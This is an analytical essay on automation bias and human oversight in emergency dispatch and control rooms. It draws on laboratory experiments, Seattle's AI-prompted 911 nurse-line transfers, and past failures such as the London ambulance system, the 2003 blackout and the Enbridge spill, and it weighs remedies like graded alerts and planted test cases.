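*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests whether doctors become worse at finding growths in the bowel unaided after they start using software that marks possible ones. Four centres in Poland introduced such software, and their doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without it.

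A fall of about a fifth within months is large, and the doctors were experienced. If the software caused it, Bainbridge was too optimistic to expect the danger mainly with the next generation of workers. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The patients in the second period may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have had more examinations to do each day. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they had no comparison group of centres without the software over the same months. A trial that introduced the software at different centres at different times would give a much firmer answer.

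Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing a coloured box around each growth may scan the screen less actively when the software is off, and this might pass after a few days without it. If she had lost skill, she would look at a growth and fail to recognise it, which would take longer to correct. Either problem would lower the share of examinations in which doctors find an adenoma, so that measure can't distinguish between them.

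Short spells of automation seem to do little lasting harm. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do three flight tasks manually for ten minutes, let software do one of them for ten minutes and then take it back, repeating this cycle four times. A comparison group never used the software. The researchers found no lasting loss of performance after the return to manual control. With only six people for each automated task, they could have missed a small loss, and people are unlikely to forget much in ten minutes.

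The same participants did not supervise the software very well, however. It sometimes behaved slightly oddly, for instance by letting a target drift. When the researchers asked at the end of a block what they had noticed, participants reported half of the oddities in steering, 40% in the gauges and only 25% in fuel management. They may have noticed some of the others but forgotten them by then.

### From the simulator to the dispatch desk

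Experience probably gives dispatchers some protection that students lack. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years in the job relied less on the software, with a difference of about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1 between the least and most experienced groups. Experts who were more confident in their unaided judgement also relied on the software slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. AI Frontiers, however, argues that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. The two positions are compatible, because an expert who trusts software less will also reject some of its good advice. The Copenhagen dispatchers, who gained nothing measurable from their alerts, may have been an example.

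Laboratory results are probably a better guide to how a wrong recommendation affects an operator than to how often one occurs, because experimenters use software that fails often enough to study. In the flight simulation, even the better constant software missed two faults every ten minutes. In the earlier dispatch example, an operator would encounter a missed cardiac arrest about once in 16 shifts. She has far less chance than the laboratory participants to learn that the software fails, so her attention could fall further than theirs did. But she talks to every caller, while they had only a needle on a gauge to alert them.

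Attention also depends on how many tasks a person has. People who had nothing else to do caught the software's failures very well over half an hour, but that software failed every few minutes. Giving the panel to someone with no other duties might not work as well when the software rarely misses anything, because that person would soon reach Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

None of these experiments followed dispatchers in a working emergency centre. The nurses and pathologists knew they were taking part in research and that no patient would suffer from a mistake, which could have made them either more careful or less. The laboratory sessions lasted half an hour, whereas a dispatcher may use the same panel for years, including on nights when she is tired or the queue never clears. The experiments therefore can't show how much her attention will fall. A centre would have to measure that in its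 own recordings, starting before it switched the software on.

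## What has happened in real control rooms

Seattle's Fire Department used software to review finished 911 calls for several years before it let software prompt dispatchers during live ones. That put it in a good position to compare dispatching before and after the prompts, but it has not published a comparison. Evidence about attention in working control rooms comes mainly from news reports and official investigations of failures.

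Four older failures are well documented: a London ambulance system in 1992, the North American blackout of 2003, a Michigan oil spill in 2010 and a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. Like dispatchers, grid and pipeline operators work from screens and have to judge whether an alert, or the lack of one, matches what is happening outside.

### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

In February 2022, Seattle opened a nurse line for 911 callers with minor problems. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected dispatchers to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it. American Medical Response (AMR), the contractor that provides most of the city's basic ambulance transport, runs the line from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send an Uber to take the caller to a clinic or order an ambulance.

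In December 2023, Seattle added software to the process from Corti, a Danish company whose technology had detected cardiac arrests in research on Danish emergency calls. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the software now monitors every medical 911 call and messages the dispatcher when a call seems suitable for the nurse line. This is management by consent, because the call is diverted only if the dispatcher transfers it.

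If a dispatcher wrongly follows a nurse-line prompt, a sick person may wait for hours, and the dispatcher may never hear about it. A dispatcher who wrongly follows a cardiac-arrest alert sends an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it, but the crew soon finds out.

Transfers to the nurse line rose after the prompts began. In a 2024 Corti press release, the Fire Department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase. A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the true figure was 32%. If the number of medical calls had stayed the same, about 24% of the callers now going to the nurse line would previously have stayed with the Fire Department. But call numbers have been rising, which could account for part of the increase.

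The increase is hard to interpret even if the prompts caused all of it. Dispatchers may previously have overlooked callers whom a nurse could help, in which case the prompts improved their decisions. They may also have started accepting prompts without weighing them. To tell these apart, the city would need to know how often and how quickly dispatchers accept prompts, and what happens to the patients.

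A second result is weak evidence that at least some dispatchers still depart from the prompts. Sayre had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. Beekman reports that, according to an account of a symposium in 2025, Sayre said this hadn't happened. Dispatchers take similar calls, so their transfer rates should have moved closer together if they had all followed every prompt and transferred nobody else. Without that, the gap can even widen as transfers rise. For example, if one dispatcher used to transfer 10% of her calls and another 20%, and both now transfer 32% more, their rates are 13.2% and 26.4%.

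Dispatchers who use their own judgement may still use it badly, and Seattle has little way of knowing whether they do. In May 2026 the department had no measure of whether the software had improved outcomes for callers. It also doesn't know how long callers wait for ambulances ordered by nurses, because the city exempted those ambulances from its time standards and stopped tracking them when the nurse line opened. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that most people transferred to the line still go to hospital by ambulance, so the exemption affects most of them. Some other cities with nurse lines have kept their time standards and automatically upgrade a delayed response.

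The city defends the prompts mainly by saying that a person makes the decision. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers have the final authority and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. At a council committee meeting in September 2026, Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said that the department has a limited number of units and a rapidly growing number of calls. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reports this and his admission that the department doesn't track calls after the transfer. The city and AMR also say that the nurse line generally helps patients with less serious problems and frees ambulances for emergencies.

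The absence of penalties meets one condition for effective oversight by protecting the dispatcher's authority, but it doesn't ensure her attention. In *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, Beekman reports that Scoggins told the committee the software reacts to the caller's words, pace and tone. The dispatcher hears the same caller, so she has the evidence she needs to disagree. But without feedback on the patients she transfers, she can't learn which prompts to distrust.

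Criticism grew in the autumn. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that a city technology officer warned the Fire Department about equity risks in 2019 and recommended sharing details with the public. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) lists accents, disabilities and race among the possible sources of bias. The department introduced the live prompts without having acted on the warning. In November 2026, experts called on the department to suspend the prompts until it had completed a public evaluation.

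An evaluation is under way at the University of Washington. City officials announced it at the September meeting without giving details, and NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, an AI-assisted summary of the November reporting, mentions no results or date for releasing them. A useful evaluation would include both patients whom dispatchers transferred after a prompt and similar patients they kept. It would also look separately at callers with strong accents, because software that misreads a caller's tone might recommend the nurse line to the wrong people.

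Pamela Hogan's death often comes up in connection with the prompts, although they can't have caused it. Hogan, 71, called 911 in 2022, and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling back several times, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, which denied the allegations partly because nobody knows exactly when she died or whether the wait killed her. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

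A dispatcher made the transfer in the Hogan case without the software, whose live prompts began only in December 2023. Yet OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public list of incidents, links the software to "at least one wrongful death lawsuit", almost certainly the Hogan case. Anyone who counted incidents from such lists would wrongly blame the software for that transfer. The software is connected to the case through the contract, because the lax rules that allowed Hogan's wait still apply to callers whom the prompts help send to the nurse line.

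Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (August 2026) covers Corti Assistant, an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the app, and patients can refuse it. Crews also check the transcript before they copy anything into the medical record. Readers can also confuse this app with the software on 911 calls, which the assessment doesn't cover. As of June, the city did not tell 911 callers that software was listening.

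Seattle therefore provides clear evidence of poor monitoring, but hardly any about whether its dispatchers pay less attention than they did before 2023.

### Automatic dispatch in London

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service received between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day and handled them on paper. A call-taker wrote the details on a form and looked up the location. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who removed duplicate reports and passed the rest to an allocator for one part of the city. The allocator kept track of the vehicles in that area and decided which one to send.

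On 26 October the service changed to a computer that was meant to do most of this. It tracked the vehicles by radio, chose one and sent the job to a screen in the cab, with staff choosing a vehicle themselves only in the most complex cases. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) traces how the arrangement broke down within hours:

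1. The computer needed almost perfect information about where each vehicle was and what its crew was doing. Radio messages failed in some places, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong buttons or took a different vehicle from the one the computer expected.
2. Working from wrong information, the computer sent two ambulances to one patient, or sent one from further away than necessary.
3. It also produced messages asking staff to sort out problems. These arrived faster than staff could deal with them, and older ones scrolled off the top of the screen.
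4. Patients waited longer, so callers rang again and added to the queue. Frustrated crews reported their status less reliably, which made the computer's information worse.

A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. If three problem messages arrive each minute and staff clear two, 60 are waiting after an hour. The backlog grows faster if unanswered messages lead to more messages, as they did in London.

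The staff also lost most of what had helped them understand the situation. The service had rearranged the room, so they sat in unfamiliar places, away from the colleagues they used to solve problems with. They had no paper forms to fall back on. An allocator who suspected the computer had chosen badly could no longer check her own record of the vehicles for a better choice.

This resembles the loss of the operator's picture that Bainbridge described, but London's staff were busy throughout rather than slowly becoming passive. They lost the picture on the first day because the new arrangement took away their means of building one. There is no sign that they trusted the computer too much or stopped checking it. Allocators could not read messages that had already left the screen, however attentive they were.

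On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to choosing vehicles by hand, using printed call details from the computer. That worked reasonably well until the early hours of 4 November, when the computer slowed and then stopped. A programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory every time the computer sent a vehicle, and after about three weeks none was left. The backup didn't work, and staff returned to paper.

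The second failure was an ordinary software fault, but the inquiry found no technical failure of the computer on 26 and 27 October. It had mostly done what its designers intended, and the design was wrong. The system was also incomplete and not fully tested, and staff had not been adequately trained. Newspapers reported at the time that late ambulances might have caused 20 to 30 deaths, but nobody has confirmed that number. Health Secretary Virginia Bottomley told Parliament that the inquiry had found "a series of failures on all sides", according to Hansard (1993), the record of parliamentary debates.

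### Silent alarms in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without electricity. It began in Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy, whose operators depended on software to alert them when a line went out of service. That afternoon the alarm software stopped working without notifying them.

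According to BTW Media, the alarms failed at 2:14 p.m. and the first important line failure caused by a tree happened at 3:05 p.m. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) is the main official account of what people did between those times and afterwards.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 2:32 p.m. | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly went out; FirstEnergy's operators have seen no alarm for it |
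| 2:41 p.m. | The main server fails, and an automatic message goes to computer staff |
| 2:54 p.m. | The backup server fails too |
| 3:05 p.m. | A major line touches a tree and goes out of service |
| 3:08 p.m. | Computer staff restart the server but don't check with the operators whether the alarms work |
| 3:32 and 3:41 p.m. | Two more major lines go out |
| 3:42 p.m. | An operator tells computer staff that the alarms aren't working |
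| 4:05 p.m. | Another major line fails, and the blackout begins to spread uncontrollably |

The operators had about an hour between the first lost line and the uncontrolled spread. They could have used it to shut off power to some customers and protect everyone else. Instead they "took no action", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

The operators' inaction was an omission error, but it is less clear whether they were complacent. Their screens still showed grid readings, but after the servers failed, some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The operators got no warning that the alarms had stopped working, and the room had no large map that would have made a lost line obvious.

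The phone calls did give the operators evidence that the alarms might not be working. The 2:32 p.m. call concerned an event that should have triggered an alarm, and later callers also reported problems. An operator who hears about a real event from a neighbour and finds no alarm for it has good reason to test the alarms. The operators were slow to reach that conclusion, which looks like automation bias. But the calls came one at a time, while the operators had other work to do, and the connection between them is much easier to see in a table.

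How soon an operator should become suspicious of silence depends on how often alerts normally come. If they arrive at random,

chance of no alerts in time t = e^(−r × t)

where r is the usual number of alerts per hour. Suppose a grid control room normally gets one every ten minutes. It would then go 51 minutes without one by chance only about once in 160 times, so silence from 2:14 to 3:05 p.m. should have been a warning. At Copenhagen's rate of about five cardiac-arrest alerts a day, an eight-hour shift without any alert would happen about 19% of the time even with the software working perfectly. A dispatcher could hardly discover from silence alone that her panel had failed.

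An engineer at the regional grid operator in Indiana also lost track of software that afternoon. He turned off the automatic runs of a program that estimated the condition of the grid so that he could correct an error in it, and after fixing the error he forgot to turn them back on. This lapse of attention did not come from watching a reliable machine for too long.

Investigators were wary of blaming the alarms for the blackout. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), which explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and looks instead to decisions by people and organisations, such as letting trees grow too close to the lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists "inadequate situational awareness" at FirstEnergy as the first group of causes. This phrase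 accurately describes the operators' ignorance but doesn't explain it, because they would have been just as unaware if they had been asleep, overworked, or alert in front of a screen that had stopped showing alarms.

### Seventeen hours of alarms in Michigan

In July 2010, an oil pipeline operated by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan, and oil ran into a creek and then the Kalamazoo River. The alarms worked, but the controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, explained them away and did not realise for more than 17 hours that the pipeline had broken. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2012.

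| Time in Michigan | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe breaks during a planned shutdown, and alarms appear in Edmonton |
| 9:25 p.m. | Someone calls 911 about a strong smell |
| 26 July, about 4 a.m. | Controllers restart the pipeline and pump for about an hour |
| About 7:20 a.m. | They restart it again for about half an hour |
| 11:17 a.m. | A worker from a local gas company phones to report oil on the ground |

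Enbridge's software compared the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it and raised an alarm when the amounts didn't match. A leak causes a mismatch, but so does column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms inside the pipe. Vapour pockets are harmless and can easily form during a shutdown. The controllers and the specialist who advised them on the alarms decided that column separation was the cause.

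Their mistake made the spill much worse, because operators clear a vapour pocket by pumping in more oil. About 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons spilled escaped during the two restarts, which together lasted about an hour and a half of the 17 hours.

Enbridge already had a rule for this situation. After an earlier spill in 1991, it required controllers to shut a line down if they couldn't resolve such a problem within ten minutes. A calculation with invented figures shows why that was sensible. Suppose that before the restart only one such alarm in 200 meant a leak, and that pumping removes a vapour pocket within ten minutes in 95% of cases but never restores pressure in a broken pipe. If the pressure has not recovered after ten minutes,

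chance of a leak = 1 / (1 + 199 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

A 9% chance of pumping oil into a river is easily enough reason to stop. The controllers kept pumping well past ten minutes, and then restarted the line after the first attempt failed.

The controllers' error is closer to disuse than to over-reliance, because they overruled software that was right. It was not a vigilance decrement, since they noticed the alarms and discussed them with colleagues and the specialist over several shifts. Earlier false alarms probably made the harmless explanation more believable, but the controllers investigated the alarms and reached the wrong conclusion, rather than ignoring them as a fatigued nurse might.

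More attention of the same kind would therefore have helped little. The NTSB criticised Enbridge for inadequate training and a culture in which staff departed from procedures. A controller who followed the ten-minute rule could have prevented most of the spill without knowing that the pipe had broken.

The response to the 911 calls went wrong in a similar way. Firefighters responded to the first report of a smell, looked for a gas leak and found nothing. Call-takers then told later callers that crews had already checked. But each new call was evidence that the smell was still there, just as pressure that stays low after pumping is evidence of a leak. A call-taker or program that treats repeated reports as duplicates can lose that evidence.

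### A false alert with no faulty software

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. A person decided to send it, whereas software issued ShakeAlert's false earthquake alert in Nevada by itself.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates emergency alerts in the United States, found that a night-shift supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The day-shift supervisor misunderstood who was meant to take part and was not ready to oversee it. Staff heard a recorded message that included the word "exercise" but also, by mistake, "this is not a drill". One officer, who said he had believed the threat was real, chose the live alert from a menu and answered yes to the confirmation prompt.

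The software had made no recommendation, so automation bias and complacency don't explain the error. The officer may have missed the word "exercise", but that would be a lapse in listening to a voice on a loudspeaker rather than in supervising a machine. The confirmation question gave no real protection, because the person who had just made the decision had to judge it again a moment later without any new information.

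The agency did not require a second person to confirm the alert. A second person would probably have stopped it, because the other officers in the room understood that it was a drill. The agency also had no message ready to correct a false alert. Staff posted on social media after about 13 minutes that there was no threat, but the correction didn't reach phones until 38 minutes after the warning.

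Hawaii is a useful contrast for anyone who wants people to keep the decision. A person had full control and enough time to ask a colleague, but no procedure made him ask. A rule that two people must agree addresses that problem directly, whereas software that judged whether an attack was real would have created a different one.

### What investigators don't see

All five cases became known because something went wrong or a reporter asked questions. Nobody opens an inquiry when an allocator overrules a bad choice of ambulance and the patient gets help on time. In Seattle, if a dispatcher refuses a nurse-line prompt and the caller turns out to be having a heart attack, the ambulance trip looks like any other in the department's statistics.

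Collecting more failures would not solve this. Suppose that investigators find an inattentive operator in 60 out of 100 accidents. That sounds like strong evidence that inattention causes accidents, but it depends on how often operators are inattentive when nothing happens:

| Inattentive on ordinary shifts | Odds of inattention in accidents | Odds on ordinary shifts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
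| 20% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6 |

In the first row, inattention is no more common in accidents than at other times, so the accidents are not evidence that it caused them. In the second row, it is strongly associated with accidents. Investigators who study only accidents can't tell which row applies. They would need to examine ordinary shifts with the same care, which they rarely have the money or authority to do.

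To an investigator who knows that the pipe had broken, every alarm also looks like a clear sign of the break, but the controllers had to compare those alarms with others that had turned out to be harmless. To judge their decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alarms there had been in earlier years and what share of them signalled a real break.

Investigators usually have no direct record of what an operator was paying attention to. They can use a log to show that an alarm appeared and that someone pressed a key, but not whether that person read the message first. Operators' own accounts help, although they give them after the accident, when they may have forgotten details and may fear losing their jobs. Laboratory researchers can compare an operator's performance with and without software, but investigators cannot, because they have only the events of that day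 to study.

Case records are much better at showing how a failure developed. The London inquiry traced how wrong vehicle positions led to repeat calls, and the blackout investigators found that computer staff had restarted a server without asking the operators about the alarms. An accuracy test on past calls would have found neither problem. A single documented case is also enough to show that alarm software can fail for well over an hour without its users realising, though it can't establish how often that happens or whether it happens more often than the failures the software prevents.

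Small errors are the easiest to lose. People learned that an Arkansas voice agent had sent crash callers to a website because, as Taylor reports, a dispatcher mentioned it to a television station. For errors in general,

known errors = all errors × chance that somebody notices and reports one

Suppose Seattle transfers 8,000 callers a year to the nurse line and 1% of them, or 80, should have had an ambulance at once. If only one in 50 of these errors were discovered, the city would learn of one or two a year. It would learn of the same number if its dispatchers made only one or two such errors and all of them were discovered.

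## Can attention be kept without giving the time back?

A human check takes just as long when the checker isn't paying attention. In a hypothetical dispatch centre, software raises 100 alerts for cardiac arrest, and 18 are real, about the same share as in Copenhagen. A dispatcher spends 20 seconds checking each alert before an ambulance leaves.

| | Attentive dispatcher | Inattentive dispatcher |
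|---|---|---|
| False alerts stopped, out of 82 | 57 (70%) | 16 (20%) |
| False alerts that still send a crew | 25 | 66 |
| Delay to each real patient | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Real alerts wrongly rejected (5%) | about 1 | about 1 |

Each dispatcher spends 33 minutes on the 100 checks. A dispatcher who approves nearly everything would probably also reject fewer real alerts, but using 5% for both keeps the comparison simple.

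### When a check is worth having

The check is worth having if the false responses it prevents would do more harm than the delays and wrong rejections it causes:

(1 − p) × r × F > p × (D + w × M)

Here p is the share of alerts that are real, and r is the checker's catch rate, the share of false alerts she stops. F is the harm from one false response, D the harm from delaying help to one real patient, w the chance that she rejects a real alert, and M the harm when she does. The lowest acceptable catch rate is therefore

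r = p × (D + w × M) / ((1 − p) × F)

Earlier figures give rough values for cardiac arrest. A delay of 20 seconds lowers a 10% chance of survival by about 0.25 percentage points, and going without CPR lowers it by perhaps 12.5. Suppose the service would accept 225 unnecessary journeys to save one life. If one unnecessary journey counts as 1, then D is about 0.56 and M about 28, so

r = 18 × (0.56 + 0.05 × 28) / 82 ≈ 43%

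The service does much better with the attentive dispatcher checking the software's decisions than with the software alone, but with the inattentive one, it would do better to let the software send ambulances by itself. Wrong rejections account for about 70% of the harm the check does, so making the check more accurate would help more than making it faster.

| Change to the example | Catch rate needed |
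|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Delay does three times as much harm | 68% |
| A false response does three times as much harm | 14% |
| The dispatcher never rejects a real alert | 12% |
| Half of all alerts are real | over 100% |

In the last row, even a perfect catch rate would not justify the check, because too many of the alerts the dispatcher delays are real. A centre that buys better software may therefore have to drop a check that used to be worthwhile. The formula leaves out the dispatcher's time, which other callers may need, and the value of having a person accountable for the decision.

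Emergency services already use some possible remedies for inattention, such as graded alerts and sending help before the check is complete. The practice of planting test cases comes from airports, and the evidence for handing tasks back to operators and for training on failures comes from laboratories.

### Fewer alerts, or graded ones

Raising the alert threshold saves the time spent on false alerts, but the software then misses more real events, which the operator has to catch. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested how well people can do this. In a flight simulation, 65 engineering students steered, managed fuel and watched gauges that developed 16 faults every ten minutes. Four groups had an alarm that missed between one and five of the faults, and a fifth group had no alarm.

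All four groups with an alarm dealt with more faults than the group without one. By the last ten minutes, the students whose alarm missed five faults did about as well as the other alarm groups. But they were looking at the gauges as much as the students without an alarm, and they had lost their early lead in steering. An alarm that misses nearly a third of events may therefore save the operator little attention. The alarms gave no false alerts, so the experiment can't show how much people gain from fewer false alerts.

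A graded alert keeps the doubtful cases but marks them as doubtful. Suppose the software in the example splits its 100 alerts into two bands:

| Band | Alerts | Real | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable arrest | 20 | 12 | over 100% |
| Possible arrest | 80 | 6 | 16% |

The centre should send help at once for the upper band and check only the lower one, where even the inattentive dispatcher's 20% is enough. The check then delays 6 real patients instead of 18.

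Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with ordinary on-off alarms while participants also did another task. People with graded alarms trusted them more, complied with them more and did better at both tasks. When participants could check the raw data, they responded to alerts more accurately with either kind of alarm, but checking made them worse at the other task with on-off alarms and not with graded ones.

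Showing more levels of certainty may not help. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, suggest that people may simplify a four-stage alarm by responding to two of its stages in the same way. Dispatchers in the Swedish ambulance trial saw only two colours, yet they followed confident and unconfident recommendations about equally often. CAL FIRE's operators also see the software's certainty as a percentage. A colour or number probably needs a rule attached, such as "send now" for one band and "ask about breathing" for the other.

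### Asking for the operator's judgement first

The software can also hide its prediction until the operator has recorded her own view. A wildfire analyst would mark a picture as smoke or cloud before seeing the software's percentage, which adds one click. This should help with the problem in the Ohio State experiment, where nurses shown a prediction misjudged cases they handled well without one. Endsley and Kiris found that people understood a situation better when they had made more of the decisions themselves, which gives this approach some indirect support.

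This approach gives up the software's head start, which was about 20 seconds in Copenhagen, although dispatchers who saw the alerts gained nothing from it. A dispatcher could instead record her judgement as she goes, and the software would alert her only if its assessment differed from hers.

Most of those interruptions would be false alarms, because the Copenhagen software was right in only about one disagreement in 29. If each interruption led to one five-second question about the patient's breathing, the dispatcher would spend less than two and a half minutes asking questions for each extra cardiac arrest she might find.

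### Planting test cases

Real threats are rare in airport baggage screening, so airports add artificial ones. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. The tests give screeners feedback and more practice with threats they would otherwise rarely see.

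Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The software planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of the planted threats were also better at catching auditors who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. About 100 tests were enough for a first indication of a screener's performance, if the tests were not too easy. The researchers recommend a more reliable score when the result could lead to retraining, and reaching that reliability took over 200 tests on average.

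This is good evidence that planted cases measure detection, but not that they improve it. Screeners found more planted threats over the years, but that may be because they had become familiar with the pictures. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the pictures look artificial, which could undermine the method.

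More frequent targets can also change how readily people raise an alarm. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger found this effect in a baggage-screening experiment (*Why stop after 20 minutes?*, 2020). A screener who is quicker to suspect a bomb will find more bombs but also stop more harmless bags. In a dispatch centre, the equivalent would be sending more ambulances to people who don't need them.

The program could test dispatchers' attention by planting a bad proposal, which would keep them from real callers for less time than a fake emergency call. On a low-priority job, it could suggest an ambulance across the city when a free one is nearby. If the dispatcher approved it, the program would tell her that it was a test and send the nearer crew. One test per shift would take a few seconds and give each dispatcher about 100 tests in half a year.

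This would test whether she reads proposals, but not whether she notices a cardiac arrest when the panel shows nothing. To test that, a supervisor could play her a recorded call in a quiet hour, which would take her a few minutes.

### Handing the task back

Operators may also monitor the software better after doing its job themselves for a while. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave participants the same flight tasks as in the earlier complacency experiments, with software handling the engine gauges. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. The comparison groups left the gauges to the software throughout.

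For the first 40 minutes, all the groups were bad at noticing when the software failed. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that could get the task back detected significantly more of the failures, even though the software was doing the job again. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would have lasted a whole shift.

In a dispatch centre, operators would go without the software's help while the panel was hidden. Suppose a dispatcher acts on every correct alert and catches 10% of the arrests the software misses. At the recognition rates used earlier, 84.1% for the software and 72.5% for dispatchers alone, she and the software would together recognise 85.7% of arrests. Hiding the panel for ten minutes in every 90 would reduce that to 84.2% if nothing else changed. To make up the loss, she would have to catch about 20% of the software's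 misses during the other 80 minutes. That seems achievable, but a flight simulation is not enough evidence to assume it.

The centre can lose less time by letting the software monitor calls during the manual period and show its alert only if the dispatcher hasn't recognised the arrest after, say, 30 seconds. It can also return the task only to dispatchers whose results on planted tests have fallen, as in the second group. Choosing ambulances by hand is safest in quiet hours, but practice on the few calls that come in then may not prepare dispatchers for the many that come in during a storm.

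### Training on the software's failures

Telling people that software can fail has little effect until they see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft's air supply with software that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the software might fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the software also missed two of the ten faults during training.

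In the test that followed, the software worked well for nine faults and then missed one. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the software missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice). The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training. The advantage of training is that people can learn this without anyone being hurt. With only about ten people in each group, the percentages are very rough.

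The lesson also didn't carry over to wrong diagnoses. When the software gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, in about equal numbers from the two groups. An earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues found the reverse: students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system any more closely when there was no alarm. Training for dispatchers would therefore have to include both false alerts and arrests that the panel misses.

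In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar task. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 20.4% of the students who had not yet seen it fail followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one earlier wrong diagnosis. In the groups that worked with the software longest, the students who had seen a failure also looked at slightly more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%) without taking significantly longer. This is the most direct evidence that people can be more attentive without losing the time saved.

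Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Five of them had looked at all the evidence against it, but four of those five didn't seem to have taken it in. Similarly, a rule that makes a dispatcher ask about breathing won't help if she no longer listens properly to the answer.

These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But training that reduces errors over a few hours may not prevent them over years on the job. Alberdi (2009) considers it too simple to blame complacency and treat training as the natural defence, as people often do, when an experienced operator misses a target that the computer failed to highlight.

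Reminders are probably even less effective. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts for inattentive drivers. Kahn and colleagues report that users could easily ignore the accompanying instructions, and that the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation the following April.

Training on failures doesn't lengthen calls, but it takes staff away from their dispatch work. Two hours every three months for 20 dispatchers would take 160 hours a year, about four weeks of one person's work.

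### Sending help before the check is complete

All of these remedies are meant to improve the check. A centre can also send the ambulance as soon as the alert appears and have the dispatcher question the caller while the crew gets moving. In the example, the 18 real patients then lose no time to the check. The attentive dispatcher recalls 57 crews after 20 seconds, when some will still be at the station.

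If R is the harm from sending and recalling a crew, this is better than checking first when

(1 − p) × r × R < p × D

With the earlier values, R has to be less than about 18% of the harm from a complete false journey. If such a journey would keep a crew busy for half an hour, the limit is just over five minutes. A crew recalled within seconds should be free much sooner than that.

Inattention does less damage here too. The inattentive dispatcher still lets 66 crews go to false alerts, but no real patient waits for her approval. The dispatcher also has time to ask more questions, and the centre can forbid a recall unless the caller gives clear evidence that it is safe, such as saying that the patient is talking. Both should reduce wrong rejections, which caused most of the harm in the original check.

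CAL FIRE seems to work partly in this way, since its intelligence chief has said the agency starts sending resources when a detection arrives. That statement doesn't measure the practice's effect. To do so, a service would need to record how many crews it recalled, how far they had travelled and whether another patient waited because those crews had been sent. It should also check whether dispatchers ask fewer questions once they know help is on its way.

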